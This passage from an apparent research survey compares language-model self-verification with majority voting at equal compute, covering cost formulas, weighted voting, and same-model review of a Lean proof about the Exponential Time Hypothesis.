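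A keyword doesn't show whether the recheck was sound or changed the answer. If most rechecks only confirm what the model has already written, as *Self-Verification Dilemma* found, it is hard to see how they could already have provided the benefit of a separate check. The four families also differ in their training and in how accurately they solve problems, so the link between frequent rechecking and small gains may not be causal. An experiment that suppressed rechecks during solving and then tested whether a separate call produced larger gains would be more informative.

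Lu and colleagues also use this explanation to reconcile their results with those of Song and colleagues, who found that self-verification improves with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues studied older base models, which had no reasoning training and presumably rechecked themselves less. Among the post-trained models, Lu and colleagues found larger gains from self-verification in the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families than in Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

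Even without this explanation, the two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues found growth in the relative gap, whereas verifier gain is an absolute difference. In the Qwen-2 table, the absolute gap from self-verification is 2.78 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.28 at 72 billion. A model can get better at finding its own errors while its gain in points stays flat or falls.

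### Why comparisons and agent tasks still show gains

Lu and colleagues recommend against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers. Yet OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B chose better among its own programs when it compared them in pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its success rate on terminal tasks from 79% to 88.0% by judging its own attempts. Both models are newer than those Lu and colleagues tested, but how a model checks its work probably matters more than how new it is.

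A second solution helps the judge find errors because it can look where the two solutions differ, whereas asking whether a single solution is correct mostly repeats a check that a reasoning model has already done. Comparison can't reveal a mistake that every attempt contains. Song and colleagues also found that the benefit of paired comparisons shrank from one round of a knockout tournament to the next, which they attribute to the judge being most likely to mistake the surviving wrong solutions for correct ones.

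The low gains that Lu and colleagues measured also don't rule out an improvement from ranking. A judge that accepts every solution has a verifier gain of zero, but it may still assign a higher probability of Yes to the correct solutions, and best-of-N would then choose a correct one. DeepSeek V4 Flash used its token probabilities to rank solutions in this way.

In agent tasks, the record of an attempt includes error messages and test results from the computer. This evidence does not come from the model's misconceptions, although the model may still misread it. A model that wrongly expected a command to work can see in the record that the command failed. Lu and colleagues studied only single answers and suggest tasks with several turns for future work.

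Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's judgement of its own work, depending on the training tasks. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on agent tasks became a better judge of its own full solutions on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, although its accuracy as a solver rose by only 1.6 and 3.4 points. The paper attributes the better judging to the multi-turn interaction in agent tasks, which it describes as promoting step-by-step checking of the process. However, training on all five fields together made judging worse on some benchmarks.

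DeepSeek V4 Flash also chose among its own attempts at least as well as an outside judge, gpt-5.6-luna, did. If DeepSeek is lenient towards its own mistakes, this did not make it choose worse than the outside judge, although the comparison is rough because the scoring methods differed.

### Same-model review of a proof

A theorem from October 2026 shows how an AI developer can combine same-model review with a mechanical check. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the 3-SAT problem. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, even the best algorithm needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to n.

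Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the exponential time hypothesis. An internal research version of Claude discovered an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. The algorithm also counts the combinations of values that satisfy the conditions. The result has a formal proof in Lean, which lets a program check every step.

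Claude also took part in the review. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that it was "reviewed by other instances of the same models". AI models also checked the Lean proof against the printed one, a comparison that no program can do mechanically.

The proof checker checks whether each step is valid and whether the steps prove the theorem in the Lean file. A lenient reviewer cannot make it accept an invalid step, so correlated errors between instances of Claude do no harm here. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) mentions two obvious requirements, that the code contain no placeholder for a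 missing proof and no extra axioms.

The models had to judge whether the Lean file matches the printed paper in both the theorem and its proof. If the Lean file defined 3-SAT or running time wrongly, the checker would have verified a different theorem. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read it but did not compare it with the paper.

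OpenAI's model also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the proof's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. The running-time bound in that statement is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still low enough to refute the hypothesis. The conclusion that the hypothesis is false therefore does not depend on instances of Claude agreeing with one another.

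Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI system can change the meaning of a proof while translating it into Lean, and that Lean will accept the new version as long as it is valid. They report such a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The theorem would still be proved despite a mismatch, but readers of the paper could learn an argument that does not work.

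Same-model review is most exposed to correlated errors when an instance compares the printed argument with the Lean version. If Claude fills a gap in the argument without noticing while writing the Lean version, another instance may fill the same gap while comparing the two. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied and validated the paper on an earlier result of Claude's, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Claude also produced a formal proof.

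Outside work on the 3-SAT proof has since made it less dependent on such comparisons. The Lean proofs from both companies measured running time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, had Claude agents write most of the argument connecting the two models in Lean, where the checker could verify it. Some steps are still in prose. According to Toledo's records, as quoted by Novaknown, someone still has to judge by reading whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one, since the match has not been proved.

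## Comparing self-verification with majority voting at equal cost

Even if a model can catch some of its own mistakes, writing verdicts takes computation that could instead be used to generate more solutions for a majority vote. Early comparisons ignored this tradeoff and gave both methods the same number of solutions. Singhi and colleagues repeated such a comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solver and a fine-tuned copy as the checker, which wrote 32 verdicts on each solution. Verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but once they counted the computation spent on verdicts, voting used computation more efficiently at most budgets.

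### A common unit

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Suppose a solution has T_S tokens and a verdict has T_V. Writing S solutions and V verdicts on each then takes

2P × (T_S × S + T_V × S × V)

operations. If λ = T_V / T_S is the length of a verdict relative to a solution, this equals 2P × T_S × S(1 + λV). The factor 2P × T_S is the cost of one solution, so the total cost, measured in solutions, is

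C(S, V) = S(1 + λV).

The cost formula can leave out model size because the solver and the verifier have the same number of parameters. If the verifier were ten times as large, each verdict would add ten times as much to the cost. For majority voting, V is zero, so the cost is S.

In the Llama experiment λ was 2, so a solution with 32 verdicts took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units. A budget of 256 units allows 256 votes or about four checked solutions. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, four solutions include a correct one only 59% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would fail the other 41% of the time. A vote over 256 solutions would almost certainly succeed if no wrong answer is nearly as common as the right one. With four verdicts per solution instead of 32, the same budget covers 28 solutions, but each score is less reliable.

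### Six comparisons

Singhi and colleagues tried up to 256 solutions and, with the fine-tuned verifiers, up to 32 verdicts on each. Verification used best-of-N. The table gives compute as a multiple of what majority voting needed to reach its best result.

| Model and kind of verifier | Test set | Compute to match the vote | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH, 128 problems | 8× | 3.8 points (about 5 problems) | 128× |
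| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH, 128 problems | 64× | 5.4 points (about 7 problems) | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024, 30 problems | 16× | Success rate almost doubled | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH, 128 problems | 4× | 1.7 points (about 2 problems) | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond, 64 problems | Not stated | 2.5 points (1 or 2 problems) | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025, 30 problems | 4× | 2.5 points (about 1 problem) | 16× |

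In the first row, majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Eight times that is about 1,000 units, enough for 16 solutions with 32 verdicts each. The 3.8-point gain took about 16,000 units, close to the 16,640 used by the largest combination tested (256 solutions with 32 verdicts each). More votes add nothing at this scale, so the operator has to decide whether a few points are worth a hundred times the computation.

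Verification helped more on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the fine-tuned Llama verifier raised accuracy by up to 30% relative to majority voting, which would mean going from 40% to as much as 52%, for example. This figure is rough because a random sample of 128 problems contains only a few dozen at that level.

Most of the gains in the table are too small to trust individually. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods on 150 questions at a time, and its 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy ranged from ±2.6 to ±6.3 points. The test sets here were smaller. The best result for the fine-tuned verifiers also comes from 54 combinations of S and V, while the best for the vote comes from nine sizes, which could inflate the verifiers' lead.

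The advantage of voting at low budgets is better supported than the exact multiples. It appeared with every model and follows from how few solutions a small budget leaves for the verifier. The multiples are less certain because Singhi and colleagues doubled S and V at each step, and because a difference of one problem can move the crossing point of two nearly flat curves by a large factor.

### Dividing a budget between solutions and verdicts

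An operator who decides to verify has to divide a fixed amount of compute between generating solutions and generating verdicts on them. More solutions make it more likely that at least one is correct, but the system may fail to select it if there are too few verdicts.

To find the best division, Singhi and colleagues plotted success against compute for each number of solutions, letting the number of verdicts vary along the curve. They smoothed the curves and noted which one was highest at each budget. This gave the best number of solutions as a function of compute, to which they fitted a power law. They then did the same for verdicts. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the results were

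S_best ∝ C^0.57 and V_best ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the compute, the best number of solutions therefore rises by a factor of 10^0.57, or about 3.7, and the best number of verdicts per solution by 10^0.39, or about 2.5. If 16 solutions with 8 verdicts each were the best use of 272 units, the rule would give about 59 solutions with 20 verdicts each for ten times that budget.

| Model | Exponent for solutions | Exponent for verdicts | Effect of ten times the compute |
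|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× solutions, 2.5× verdicts |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× solutions, 2.1× verdicts |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× solutions, 2.7× verdicts |

For all three models, the best number of solutions grows faster with budget than the best number of verdicts, but the rules cannot hold at every scale. When each solution has many verdicts, the cost is roughly λSV, so ten times the budget lets the product of S and V grow only about tenfold. The last two rules would require it to grow by factors of about 12 and 13. They describe the budgets that Singhi and colleagues tested but are a poor basis for extrapolation.

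The exponents also don't give a starting point. In most of the experiments, good results required at least 32 verdicts per solution because single verdicts were noisy. The fine-tuned Llama verifier's advantage of up to 16 times over the prompted one suggests that better verdicts considerably reduce the compute needed.

### Costs outside the formula

The value of λ came from the limits on output length (2,048 tokens for a fine-tuned verdict and 1,024 for a solution), so the actual ratio may have been different. If verdicts were on average no longer than solutions, a solution with 32 verdicts would take 33 units of compute instead of 65, and verification would need about four times as much compute as the vote to match it, instead of eight times.

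Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the compute used to write and check solutions to AIME 2025 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the solutions, and Heimdall, a verifier that other researchers had trained from the same model, checked them. Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations and checking each of them once took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ in total, so checking a solution took about 1.5 times as much compute as writing it.

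That figure includes the compute for reading the solution, which the formula leaves out. A model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one. If a verdict is twice as long as the solution, reading the solution raises the compute per verdict from 2 units to about 3, and a solution with 32 verdicts then takes 97 units. Software can avoid most of this extra compute by storing the model's internal states for the solution and reusing them for all 32 verdicts. Pairwise judging benefits less, because the text changes with each opponent.

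A model reads text faster than the amount of computation suggests, because a graphics processor can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. On one H100, Montgomery and colleagues needed 1,434 seconds to sample 32 solutions and 3,424 seconds to generate two verdicts on each, so a verdict took about 1.2 times as long as a solution. Singhi and colleagues left testing speed to future work.

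The formula also leaves out the memory and training that a fine-tuned verifier needs. The Llama verifier's training data consisted of 30,000 solutions and, before filtering, 120,000 rationales. At 2 units per rationale, generating all of it would take 270,000 units, about as much as voting over 256 solutions on each of a thousand problems. The true figure is higher, because this estimate counts a token from GPT-4o, which wrote the rationales, the same as a token from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This one-off computation is negligible for a service that answers millions of questions, but it could exceed a small project's whole inference budget.

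### Weighted voting

An operator does not have to choose between counting answers and scoring solutions. Weighted voting, which Sareen and colleagues used with their jointly trained model, combines the two:

answer = the a that maximises Σ r(sᵢ), over all solutions sᵢ with answer a,

where r(sᵢ) is the score of solution sᵢ. Suppose that five solutions reach answer A and score 0.3 each, three reach B and score 0.8 each, and one reaches C and scores 0.95. A majority vote returns A. Best-of-N returns C because of its single high score. The weighted totals are 1.5 for A, 2.4 for B and 0.95 for C, so weighted voting returns B, which has both some support and good scores.

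A related rule, pessimistic verification, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few solutions:

average score − α × ln N / (n + 1).

N is the total number of solutions, n is the number that reach the answer, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α at 0.5, the value Montgomery and colleagues used, the three answers score 0.12, 0.53 and 0.40, so B wins again. As α grows, the result approaches an ordinary vote.

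Montgomery and colleagues tested these rules on 32 solutions per problem from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter model with a scoring layer supplied the scores.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
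| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

Best-of-32 did clearly worse than majority voting on both AIME sets, but combining its self-verification scores with the vote improved on the vote alone. Scoring added only 2% to the compute used for sampling. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of two or three points is less than one problem on average. However, both ways of combining the scores with the vote also beat majority voting on GPQA and on the mathematics part of LiveBench.

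This qualifies the result of Singhi and colleagues. Verification can be worthwhile even at a low budget if a small model scores the solutions without writing a rationale, although this is no longer self-verification. Their use of best-of-N may also have made the written verdicts less effective, because it ignores how many samples agree on each answer.

Montgomery and colleagues tested that possibility by applying the pessimistic rule to Heimdall's verdicts as well. With two verdicts per solution, Heimdall overtook the small scorer only at budgets above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 35 solutions' worth. With one verdict per solution, it never overtook the scorer, even with 128 solutions. Written verdicts therefore still needed a fairly large budget, though far less than the thousand or so units the Llama verifier needed to match a plain vote.

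Their most striking figure, a 15.3-point lead for the small scorer at a limit of 13.8 minutes, is little evidence of the quality of the verdicts. Sampling one solution and judging it twice with Heimdall takes almost exactly that long, so there is only one solution to choose. At 15.7 minutes, with four solutions to choose from, the lead was 2.8 points.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, explain why weighting works. If each score is the true probability that the solution is correct, the total for each answer estimates how likely that answer is among correct solutions. They also point out that no weighting can recover an answer the model rarely or never samples. To address this, they use a trained verifier to favor promising steps while the model is still writing the solution.

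### Equal-cost tests in 2026

Mirzaei tested a self-check that needs very little compute on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The model wrote eight solutions, read all of them in one call and named the best. Mirzaei compared this method's accuracy with that of a majority vote that used the same number of output tokens. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model size | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
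|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | −7.7 | −8.1 |
| 3 billion | −4.9 | −14.1 |
| 7 billion | −2.6 | −2.4 |

Majority voting did better in every case, although the differences at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. At that size, the order on MATH-500 reversed when Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions on which every method gave a readable answer.

The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model disagreed with the vote less often. When they disagreed and exactly one was right, the model was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. Counting the tokens the model read made self-checking look worse, because the model had to reread all eight solutions to choose the best one. For the smallest model on GSM8K, the difference widened from −7.7 to −9.1 points.

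These results do not extend to verdicts that the model explains. The whole procedure generated about as many tokens as eight solutions alone, so the model must have stated its choice with almost no written reasoning.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters write four solutions to each problem. A verifier read the solutions and wrote out a check only if their answers differed. When each model checked its own solutions, accuracy was lower than with majority voting by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. With the same prompt, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier raised accuracy above majority voting by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. When it could reason freely instead of filling in a fixed form, the gains were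 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points.

They also calculated how reliable a verdict must be to overrule a vote. On a development set from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). To justify overturning a 3–1 vote, an approval must therefore be at least 32 times as likely for a correct solution as for a wrong one. This ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, was 1.6 for the models that checked themselves and 47.5 for GPT-OSS-120B. A ratio of 1.6 is still enough to break a 2–2 tie, so a weak self-check can be useful if the system consults it only for ties.

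The comparison did not use quite equal amounts of compute. Free-form checking by GPT-OSS-120B added 21% to 69% to the number of tokens, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test a vote over eight solutions. They doubt that it would have closed the gap, since the fourth solution had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points. GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as the small solvers, although it needs far more memory.

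Systems that can decline to answer are compared on the accuracy of the answers they give. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system on 100 GPQA questions. Qwen3-14B solved each question, a second model rewrote the solution as separate steps, and Qwen3-14B judged every step. The system answered 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers were right. A vote over eight solutions, which used about the same number of generated tokens, was right on 82.9% of the 35 questions where agreement was highest. The difference of 4.8 percentage points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it is unclear from this test which method is better.

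The comparison also depends on how tokens are counted, because the checking system read far more than it wrote. If read tokens count the same as written ones, it used as many tokens as 19 solutions instead of eight. With 30 solutions, the vote was right on 92.7% of the 41 questions it answered. It did better than the checking system on both measures, using about 1.6 times as many total tokens.

Before adding a verifier, an operator can use labelled problems to measure the gap between the majority vote and the best result possible from choosing among the samples. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends skipping verification where this gap is small. No verifier in the study beat the vote in those cases.

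### Where voting fails or is impossible

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that more votes can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With 100 samples, the right answer gets more votes about 10% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it almost never does. Only a method that examines the solutions can help on such problems, which may be why verification helped most on hard problems.

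Voting also requires answers that a program can match. GPQA is convenient because every answer is a letter. Gupta and colleagues point out that for free-form mathematics, the program first has to group equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Proofs and the solutions to most programming tasks cannot be grouped this way, because two correct answers may have hardly a line in common. *ProofVerifier* (2026) therefore tests verifiers by how well they choose among 48 proofs for each of 18 competition problems, with no vote to compare against.

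When majority voting isn't available, extra solutions help only if something chooses between them. The alternative to verification is to submit an arbitrary solution, so any verifier that ranks solutions better than chance will improve on that. The verification method still matters, since pairwise judging of programs did better than pointwise judging with the same number of calls.

Verdicts may also take relatively little compute in this kind of work. In the SWE-bench Lite test by Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each patch as an agent, over many steps, so a verdict was probably much shorter than the agent's work on a patch. If λ were 0.1, three verdicts on every patch would add only 30% to the compute used to write the patches.
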